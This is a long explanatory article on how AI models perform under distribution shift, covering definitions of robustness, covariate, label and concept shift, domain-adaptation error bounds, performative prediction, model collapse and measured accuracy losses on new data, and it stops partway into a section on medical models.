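# Robustness of AI systems under distribution shift: performance on new data, fail-safe design and records of data lineage

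## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to be robust?

A deployed AI system is robust if it maintains its performance in varied circumstances and limits harm in unexpected ones. Robustness matters because AI systems often do well in their developers' tests but worse in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, gives two medical examples. One model diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by using hooks at the edges of the images, which have nothing to do with the lungs. Another graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because they were taken in less than ideal lighting.

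### What a test score covers

Most current AI systems use machine learning. A developer collects examples instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a model until its outputs closely fit those examples.

In an invented example, a company wants to sell a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Three hospitals supply 120,000 images of adults, all from fixed machines in their radiology departments, and doctors label each image as showing pneumonia or not. The company splits the images at random, using 96,000 to train the model, 12,000 to choose between versions of it, and the remaining 12,000 as held-out test data. Of the test images, 1,200 show pneumonia. The finished classifier flags 1,080 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1,080 of the 10,800 images without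 pneumonia. Overall, it is right on 90% of the test images.

The classifier cannot have got this score by memorising the test images, because none of them were used in training. The score is an estimate of how it would do on further images, and with 1,200 cases of pneumonia the margin of error on the sensitivity is about 1.7 percentage points either way. That margin covers only the random variation from sampling images within the three hospitals. Freiesleben and Grote explain that a test result is a good guide to future error on the assumption that future data follow the same distribution as the data collected so far. A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input and correct answer occurs in a given setting. Checking that assumption statistically takes vast amounts of data, so developers mostly justify it from their knowledge of the field. Testing on 100,000 more images from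 the same three hospitals would shrink the margin of error but would not show how well the classifier performs at a fourth hospital.

A fourth hospital buys the classifier, but its machines and patients differ from those at the first three. This is distribution shift, which means any difference between the data distribution a developer trained the model on and the one it receives in use. Natural shift, the subject here, happens without anyone trying to cause errors, as when a hospital replaces its scanners. An adversarial input, by contrast, is one that someone has designed to make the model fail, for instance by adding noise too faint for a person to notice.

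### The model and the system around it

The classifier itself is only a mathematical function that takes in pixels and returns a score. At the fourth hospital, it is one step in a longer process. A radiographer positions the patient and takes the image, software resizes it, the classifier scores it, and any image that scores above a set threshold moves to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist reads the other images too, but on a busy day some of them wait until the next morning.

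The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an AI system broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, influence its surroundings. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, attributes the risks partly to the technology and partly to how people use it, who operates it and the social setting.

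The distinction matters in practice because either part can fail while the other is sound. If a software update at the hospital swaps black and white in every image, the function is unchanged since the test, but its scores are now worthless. If the function does badly on some group of patients, but a radiologist looks at their images straight away in any case, the error does them no harm. In the Thai study, the lighting was not part of the model, but it determined whether anyone could use the model's results. A claim that a deployed product is robust therefore has to be about the system, and a test of the model alone provides only some of the evidence for it.

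### The definition and its two halves

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This is the definition most often used in the United States. NIST took the wording from *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), a glossary for information technology in general from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. NIST is revising its framework in 2026, but the changes the White House ordered in July 2025 concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not robustness.

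The borrowed sentence covers only performance. NIST adds that in an unexpected setting the system should also "perform in ways that minimize potential harms to people". These two requirements call for different engineering. To meet the first, the company would have to make the classifier work on the fourth hospital's images. It could meet the second even if the classifier did not work on those images at all, provided the rest of the system detected the failure and no patient was worse off as a result.

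Other definitions set different requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", and a note extends this to hardware failure. No system could meet that requirement literally, because some X-rays, for example, are too blurred for anyone to find pneumonia on them. NIST's requirement of a "variety of circumstances" is achievable, but it doesn't specify which circumstances.

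The idea is older than machine learning. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces a 2010 definition of robustness as functioning correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Conventional software can often detect an invalid input, such as a letter where a number should be, and reject it. But an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine is a valid image file, so the classifier returns a score as usual, with no error message.

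### Accuracy, reliability, resilience and safety

Four neighbouring words often stand in for robustness, and each can be true of a system that is not robust.

Accuracy is closeness to the true answer, and a system can be accurate in testing without being robust. A classifier might do well on test images from three hospitals, for example, but poorly on images from a fourth. A system can also be stable without being useful. A draft ISO/IEC standard defines "stability" as producing the same output under specified changes to the input. A program that answers "no pneumonia" to every image would be perfectly stable, and it would be right on 90% of the company's test images, since 90% of them show no pneumonia, but it would never find a case. Maintaining a level of performance is useful only if that level was good to begin with, so an assessment of robustness starts from a system that already works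 under ordinary conditions.

NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. If the classifier ran for three years without a fault at one of the original hospitals, and its sensitivity then collapsed in the week the hospital replaced its scanners, it would have been reliable under the given conditions but not robust to a change in them. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training card for military project teams, similarly defines reliability as consistent performance within defined parameters and robustness as coping with inputs outside the intended design "without failing catastrophically". However, a quality model cited by ISO/IEC (2023) treats robustness as one component of reliability, so two suppliers can use the same words for different claims.

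Robustness is harder to distinguish from resilience. NIST describes resilience in one place as withstanding unexpected events and changes, and degrading gracefully where necessary, which overlaps a good deal with robustness. Elsewhere, NIST describes it more narrowly as the ability to return to normal function after an adverse event. A system can be resilient in this narrower sense without being robust. If the hospital's server fails and a spare has the classifier running again within ten minutes, the system is resilient, but its scores on unfamiliar images may be just as bad as they were before.

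Safety means that, under defined conditions, the system should not bring about a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour, a classifier that loses half its sensitivity may endanger nobody. A classifier that misses the same 10% of pneumonia cases wherever it runs is robust, but if a clinic uses it and no doctor looks at the images it leaves unflagged, one in ten pneumonia patients will be sent home untreated.

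### Robust in what respect, and to what?

A common definition is that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find this too abstract to use because it does not settle what counts as small or which output matters. They propose that anyone who calls a system robust should specify which aspect of performance has to hold steady ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). On their view, robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and a system that is robust in one context may not be in another.

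Freiesleben and Grote had earlier given the idea a more formal shape, with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes, the domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target is acceptable. In slightly simplified notation, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

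where D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures the distance between the target as it was and the target after someone has set the modifier to the value m.

The invented classifier shows how much depends on each part. In its first year, the fourth hospital takes 8,000 chest X-rays of adults, of which 800 show pneumonia. Staff take half of those 800 with a portable machine because the patients are too ill to leave their beds. None of the training images came from such a machine.

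| Images | Pneumonia cases | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, three original hospitals | 1,200 | 1,080 | 90% |
| Fourth hospital, fixed machines | 400 | 356 | 89% |
| Fourth hospital, portable machine | 400 | 284 | 71% |
| Fourth hospital, all | 800 | 640 | 80% |

A robustness claim needs a target measure, because a system can hold steady on one measure while getting worse on another. If the classifier also raises 640 false alarms among the 7,200 patients without pneumonia, it is wrong 800 times in 8,000, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as in the test. A salesperson could truthfully say that accuracy was robust to the move, even though the share of missed pneumonia had doubled from 10% to 20%. The right measure depends on the harm each kind of error does. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that selects harmless videos for children, which should exclude some acceptable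 videos rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alerts in order to catch most thieves. In the X-ray queue, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, so sensitivity is the better target. It needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise the company could keep sensitivity at 100% by flagging everybody.

Next, the tolerance. Suppose the contract allows sensitivity to fall by three percentage points. Three is a judgement about patients and not a fact about the software; Freiesleben and Grote remark that a clinical tool deserves a much tighter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. On the fixed machines the loss is one point, within the tolerance. On the portable machine it is 19. The formula says "for every m in D", so a single failure of this size is enough to sink the claim, however good the average.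 (A distance also counts improvements as changes. A hospital would presumably want to count only losses.)

The modifier is harder to identify than it appears from the table, because the patients X-rayed on the portable machine were also the sickest, and many of them probably could not sit up straight. The drop from 89% to 71% therefore does not establish that the classifier lacks robustness to portable machines. The "do" in the formula stands for an intervention, which means changing the machine and leaving everything else alone. To measure the machine's effect, the hospital would have to X-ray comparable patients on both machines. The drop is real whatever its cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

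The range of changes to consider for a product starts with its operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For automated vehicles the usual term is "operational design domain", and it might consist of motorways in dry weather. In the company's manual, the domain is "frontal chest X-rays of adults". The portable images fit that description even though the training data contained nothing like them, and such inputs are the hardest test of robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), likewise describes one aim of robustness as preserving accuracy on inputs that are within the system's domain but were not in the training and validation data.

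After the first year's results, the company could easily make its claim of robustness true by rewriting the manual to say "on fixed machines only". But the product would then be less useful, because half of the fourth hospital's pneumonia patients would be outside its domain. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to judge without knowing the domain, and a buyer has good reason to want all four parts in writing before any testing starts. ISO/IEC recommend stating the goals and choosing the measures before planning and running the tests, but they warn that tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything.

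Images from outside the domain can still arrive after the manual is rewritten, and the second half of NIST's definition applies to them. For example, the emergency department might send a chest X-ray of a six-year-old. If the software scores it like any other image and the score happens to be low, the child goes to the back of the queue because of a meaningless number. If the software instead checks the age in the file, withholds the score and refers the image to a radiologist to place in the queue by hand, the classifier is still no better at reading children's lungs, but the child's wait no longer depends on its score.

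## In what ways can new data differ from training data?

The fourth hospital differed from the first three in its machines and in how ill its patients were. Such changes harm a model's performance in different ways, and some are much easier to notice than others. Probability notation helps to distinguish them.

Write x for an input, such as an X-ray, and y for the correct answer, such as "pneumonia". The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of each pair of input and answer, and it splits into two factors in two ways:

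p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs and answers, p(x,y), can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). In the first form, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. In the second, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer, such as what the X-rays of people with pneumonia look like. When p(x,y) shifts, at least one factor in each form must have changed. In the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same form stays fixed.

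### Changing one factor at a time

In covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. The share of each answer can change as a result of covariate shift. Suppose 5% of X-rayed patients under 65 have pneumonia and 20% of those over 65 do. If half of a hospital's X-rayed patients are over 65, 12.5% of them will have pneumonia. If four-fifths are over 65, 17% will, although the risk in each age group is the same.

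In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. A family doctor sees far more influenza in January than in July, but influenza causes much the same symptoms in both months.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same. A new definition can cause this. In 2017 the main US cardiology bodies lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which changed the correct label for a reading of 135/85 even though patients' blood pressure stayed the same. Changes in behaviour can also cause concept shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, describes earlier work on models that detect students "gaming" a tutoring program. The more modern detectors had more trouble with newer data than decision trees did. Concept shift is hard to adapt to because p(y|x) is what a classifier learns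 to estimate.

The two ways of splitting p(x, y) can classify the same change differently. If a disease becomes rarer, a patient with a given cough is less likely to have it. This changes p(y|x), so an observer who looked only at that factor would report concept shift, even though the disease itself is the same as before. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, settle such cases by asking whether x causes y or y causes x. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so p(x|y) is the natural factor to hold fixed, and a change in p(y) is label shift. In card fraud, on their account, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so p(y|x) is the natural factor to hold fixed. They also found that the terms were used inconsistently. One paper in their review defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which most others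 hold constant, so a paper's formula is a more reliable guide to the type of shift than the name it uses.

Often more than one factor changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left that case out as rare and, at the time, "impossible to solve", though it seems doubtful that this case is rare. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a broader kind of shift that arises when one follows the other. The fourth hospital, with new machines and sicker patients, is probably closer to this broader kind.

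### The same test in two clinics

Label shift can make a model's positive results much less trustworthy even if the model doesn't change. For example, a test might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). If it moves from a clinic where 20% of patients are ill to one where 2% are, the share of its positive results that are correct falls from about 69% to about 16%.

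| Per 1,000 patients | First clinic, 20% ill | Second clinic, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a positive result | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| All positive results | 260 | 116 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 69% | 16% |

At the second clinic, about five in six positive results are false alarms. An ill patient is nine times as likely as a healthy one to test positive (90% against 10%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by nine wherever the test is used. The odds rise from 20:80 to 180:80 at the first clinic, but only from 2:98 to 18:98 at the second.

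Accuracy is 90% at both clinics, so it does not reveal the shift. Negative results are more reliable at the second clinic, where 0.2% of patients with a negative result are ill, compared with 2.7% at the first.

The calculation assumes that p(x|y) is fixed. If patients at the second clinic come in earlier, with milder disease, the test may miss more than 10% of them, and the shift is no longer a pure label shift.

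### New proportions and new kinds of input

In subpopulation shift, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. Overall performance is an average weighted by group size, so it can change even if performance within each group does not. At the fourth hospital, half of the pneumonia cases came from the portable machine, and overall sensitivity was 80%. If only 5% had, the same classifier's sensitivity would have been 88%.

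Biased collection is a common reason that new data differs from training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that social scientists find it easy to survey students at their own university and hard to survey prisoners, so a training sample may contain too many of these students and few or no prisoners.

If the training data contains no examples of some kind of input, the problem is worse than a change of proportions. For those inputs, p(x) was zero in training and is above zero in use. Knowing that p(y|x) "stays the same" doesn't help the developer, since no training example showed what it was. The correct answer can be new as well. A classifier built in 2019 to sort cases of pneumonia by cause could not have correctly classified a COVID-19 patient in 2020, because COVID-19 was not among its possible answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous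 Systems* counts a new class as a label shift. This is fair in that the class's p(y) has risen from zero, but there is no earlier p(x|y) that could stay the same.

### What the inputs alone reveal

A hospital has its new X-rays immediately, but confirmed diagnoses come later or sometimes not at all, so it would be useful to detect a shift from the inputs alone.

| Shift | Example | Noticeable from inputs alone? |
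|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Daytime vision model used at night | Yes, but not whether the right answers stayed the same |
| Label | More influenza in January | Usually, but covariate shift could produce the same inputs |
| Concept | New threshold for high blood pressure | No |
| Subpopulation | More portable X-rays | Yes, if the inputs differ between groups |
| New kind of input | COVID-19 in 2020 | Only if it looks unlike the training data |

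Tasche (2023) describes estimating the new share of each class from inputs alone as generally ill-posed, because many joint distributions of inputs and classes fit the same inputs perfectly. In the example of the two clinics, the input is the test result, and the second clinic might know only that 11.6% of its results are positive, against 26% at the first. If it assumes label shift, sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, and the only illness rate that yields 11.6% positives is 2%. If it assumes covariate shift, a positive result still means a 69% chance of illness and a negative one a 2.7% chance, which gives an illness rate of 10.4%. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, and collecting more unlabelled results would not show which is right. For that, the clinic needs outside knowledge, such as which way causation runs, or it must diagnose some patients by other means.

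A fault in the data pipeline can also look like a change in the population. If the average age in a hospital's records jumps, the patients may be older, or a software update may have started filling in missing ages with 99. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, stress that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. Their method reproduces the observed changes on older labelled data, treating population changes and data faults separately. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this separation generally improved their estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would improve it.

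### A limit on the error in a new setting

How bad can a model's error get after a shift? The best-known answer is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training setting the source, S, and the new setting the target, T. For any model h in the class of models that the developer is choosing from,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

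The left side is the target error, the share of cases in the new setting that h gets wrong. The source error ε_S(h) is the share it gets wrong in the training setting, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence d(S,T) measures how far apart the source and target inputs are, but only in ways that matter to models of this class. Any two models from the class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing which model is right, so unlabelled inputs are enough. To estimate a closely related divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This second divergence is near zero if the classifier does no better than chance, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier separates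 them perfectly.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. A small λ means that one model could do well in both settings.

With a source error of 10%, half the divergence at 6 percentage points and λ at 4, the target error is at most 20%.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In the target setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

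The bound is an upper limit, so the real error may be far lower. It is useless if some pair of models agrees on every image from the old hospital and disagrees on every image from the new one, because half the divergence is then 1 and the bound permits an error of 100%. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) objects that existing theories assume a single correct label for each input, although real labels are noisy. This is less of a problem for the 2010 paper, which allows the correct label to be a probability.

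### Why no method can guarantee performance under any shift

λ is hard to estimate because one of its two terms is an error in the new setting, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers there. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), which derives a related bound, says of the corresponding term that without target labels "we cannot control or estimate it". *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a consistent way to estimate λ, but it requires some target labels.

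λ can be large even when the inputs look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show this with a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both settings, so λ is 0. Suppose a developer tries to make the settings match by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both sets now run evenly from 0 to 1, and the divergence is zero. But the answer is now "yes" above ½ in the source and "yes" below ½ in the target. Any rule is wrong about each number in exactly one of the two settings, so its two error rates always add up to 100%, and λ is now 1. Reducing a rule's error on the source therefore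 increases its error on the target by the same amount.

A method that has only the old data and the new images, without their labels, cannot guarantee an error below 50% on the new images. Two new hospitals could have exactly the same X-rays, with every image that counts as pneumonia in one counting as healthy in the other. The method would give the same answers for both, so if its error were 30% in one, it would be 70% in the other.

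Such cases are unlikely in real hospitals, but ruling them out requires a fairly strong assumption. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions: that the inputs are similar in both settings, that one model in the class does well in both, and that the shift is a covariate shift. Without target labels, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if either of the first two is dropped, even if the other two assumptions hold. Covariate shift alone is a weak assumption because a fixed p(y|x) does not help with inputs that the training data do not cover. They also showed that reweighting, a popular correction that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new inputs, can greatly improve results on one task and ruin them on another, when the two tasks are indistinguishable from the available data.

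Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those data can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to obtain than labelled ones.

A model may still perform well after a shift, but promising that it will requires either an assumption about the new setting or labels from it. A modest number of labels can be enough to estimate the error, even without knowing λ. If doctors at the new hospital confirm the diagnosis for 200 randomly chosen patients and the classifier is wrong about 40 of them, its estimated error there is 20%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points.

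### Shifts that a system causes itself

The changes described so far arise independently of the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such changes external, giving the example of an ageing population, and contrasts them with changes that the model causes. For instance, a system that predicts how urgently patients need care may alter which patients turn up. Lee and Zrnic (2026) argue in *Partially Performative Prediction* that in practice a shift is rarely purely external or purely caused by the model.

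A prediction that influences its own target is called performative, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Such predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, gives video recommendations as an example of the first, because people click on what the platform displays prominently, and traffic forecasts as an example of the second, because drivers crowd onto the road that the app reports as clear.

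In medicine, both kinds of loop can mislead a model's developers. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide which patients are put on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors do not offer the machine to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they are refused the machine and die. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0%. Better machines might have saved some of these patients, but the developers can no longer learn this from the data.

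The opposite loop makes a good model look inaccurate. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 60 expected cases. Only 30 patients then have the fall, so the model appears to have doubled the true risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that this bias grows as the model does more good. Both loops are examples of concept shift, because the treatment that followed the prediction changed p(y|x).

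A model can do harm even when its performance scores do not fall. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to it, and they then die sooner still. The survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours widens, and the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before. A hospital that monitored only this measure would not detect the harm.

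The usual response to a shift is to retrain on fresh data. Whether the predictions then stabilize depends on how strongly the model influences the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simple case in which the outcome is a stable part, such as a video's quality, plus a multiple of the prediction. Suppose quality alone accounts for two minutes of viewing, and promotion adds half a minute for each minute the platform predicts. If the first prediction is 10 minutes, people watch for 7. Retraining on that gives a prediction of 7, people watch for 5.5, and further retraining brings the prediction closer to 4. At 4 the prediction is exactly right, although promotion causes half of the viewing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under the model give no reason to change it, even though a different model might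 have a smaller error.

If promotion instead adds one and a half minutes per predicted minute, the predictions grow without limit, from 10 to 17 to 27.5. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions stops this. With a penalty that halves each retrained prediction, the sequence again approaches 4. People then watch for 8 minutes, twice the prediction, but every video's prediction is off by the same factor, so the ranking by quality is correct. This relies on promotion having the same effect on every video, which a real platform could not assume.

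Generative models, which produce text or images, can feed their own training data more directly, since developers collect much of those data from the web, which now contains a great deal of model output. The training data may then drift away from the world even if the world stays the same. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. Rare cases disappear from the data first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence in 10,000 and a model generates 10,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on those sentences would then have no example of it to learn from.

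In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, worsened from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. It worsened only slightly when they kept a random 10% in each round.

Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters outside the laboratory. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data were added to the real data instead of replacing them. Xie and Hu (2026) report in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. But the remedies they review also include retaining enough real data, which requires developers to know which data are real.

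## How much performance do AI systems lose on new data, and why?

Ben-David and colleagues' bound limits how large a model's error can become after a shift, but it does not predict the error at a particular hospital. Researchers measure the actual loss by testing trained models on data from another place or time and comparing the scores with the original ones. Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points.

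### A copy of a famous test

The mildest shift to study is a new test set built in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built such test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. ImageNet has 1,000 object categories, while CIFAR-10 has ten and uses much smaller pictures. For the new ImageNet test set, the team collected Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals, which also came from Flickr, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

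All of the classifiers did worse on the new pictures, losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 83% to 72%. When an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the classifier's five best guesses, the best classifier lost 6 points, equal to about five years of progress.

Chance cannot explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. Recht and colleagues also found evidence against a common suspicion, that researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test set by trying many versions and keeping whichever scored best on it. If newer models owed their higher scores to such tuning, their lead over older models should have shrunk on new pictures, but it grew. On CIFAR-10, the best model led an older method by 12.8 points on the original test and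 by 22.4 on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidates, the ImageNet models almost regained their original scores. A few choices about which photographs to keep therefore changed the scores by about 11 points, even though the team had tried to change nothing.

### Losses between hospitals, cameras and countries

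In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with larger shifts of the kind users meet in practice. Six of them illustrate the range.

| Task | New data | Score without the shift | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumour tissue on slides | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs | Other automatic cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Recognising toxic comments | The demographic group with the worst result | 92.2 | 56.0 |
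| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Finding ears of wheat | Fields on another continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing computer code | Other projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the animals, where the score averages over species and also penalises false identifications.

A drop in score on new data can overstate the loss caused by the shift, because the new data may be harder for any model. The wheat model, for example, was trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the ears will be harder to detect. To control for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included some of the new fields, and tested both models on pictures from the new fields. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so the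 difference of 13.7 points measures what the first model lost by not training on such fields. The tumour figures lack this control because the two scores come from different hospitals' slides, so some of the 23-point drop could be due to harder slides at the new hospital.

The table is also a poor guide to how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which performance fell sharply. They also examined shifts that barely reduced performance, including those in recognizing objects for driving in different locations and predicting the ratings of Yelp reviews written by different users.

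### Does the best model on old data stay the best?

A hospital choosing between two AI products usually has only their scores on old data. Those scores are useful if the product that does better on old data also does better on new data.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher accuracy on old data usually have higher accuracy on new data too. The study plotted accuracy on old data against accuracy on new data for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. On most of the shifts tested, the points fell close to a line once both scales were stretched near 0% and 100%. For the copies of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the old test accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new one. The models still lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. A bigger model, longer training or more data of the same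 kind moved a point along the line, so developers' ordinary progress on the old test would carry over to new data.

The tumour slides were an exception. Models that were right on 95% of slides from the old hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model's score over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Later work suggests that even when models' accuracy on new data rises with their accuracy on old data, the overall trend can hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using four collections of images, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on old and new data was 0.86 (1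 would be a perfect line). They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset of the new images with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that had done better on the old data tended to do worse on these images.

An invented pair of models shows how both results can be true at once.

| Images | Model A, correct | Model B, correct |
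|---|---|---|
| Old hospitals | 80% | 90% |
| New hospital, larger group (770) | 616 (80%) | 601 (78%) |
| New hospital, smaller group (230) | 115 (50%) | 207 (90%) |
| New hospital, all (1,000) | 731 (73%) | 808 (81%) |

In this example, Model B is better at the old hospitals and, on average, at the new one, but slightly worse for more than three quarters of the new patients. A correlation shows the direction of a relation but not the size of the difference, so the figure of 77% sounds more alarming than it should.

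A search through 71,433 images for a surprising pattern could turn up only noise, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search on some of the models and reported the correlation for others. Random subsets of images kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so blurred or mislabelled images do not explain the result either. The size of the subset varied a good deal between collections. In one where models trained on photographs and paintings have to recognise sketches, the correlation reversed in a subset of only 250 of the 3,929 images.

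The chest X-ray subset makes some medical sense. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital that treats many such patients might be better served by a model with lower overall performance.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant features, can also reverse the relation. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use details of the example that have nothing to do with the task. This does little harm on familiar data, but in a new setting those details change, and the model's answers change with them.

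### Medical models at new hospitals

Medical researchers often report a model's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pure label shift does not change AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how common the illness is.

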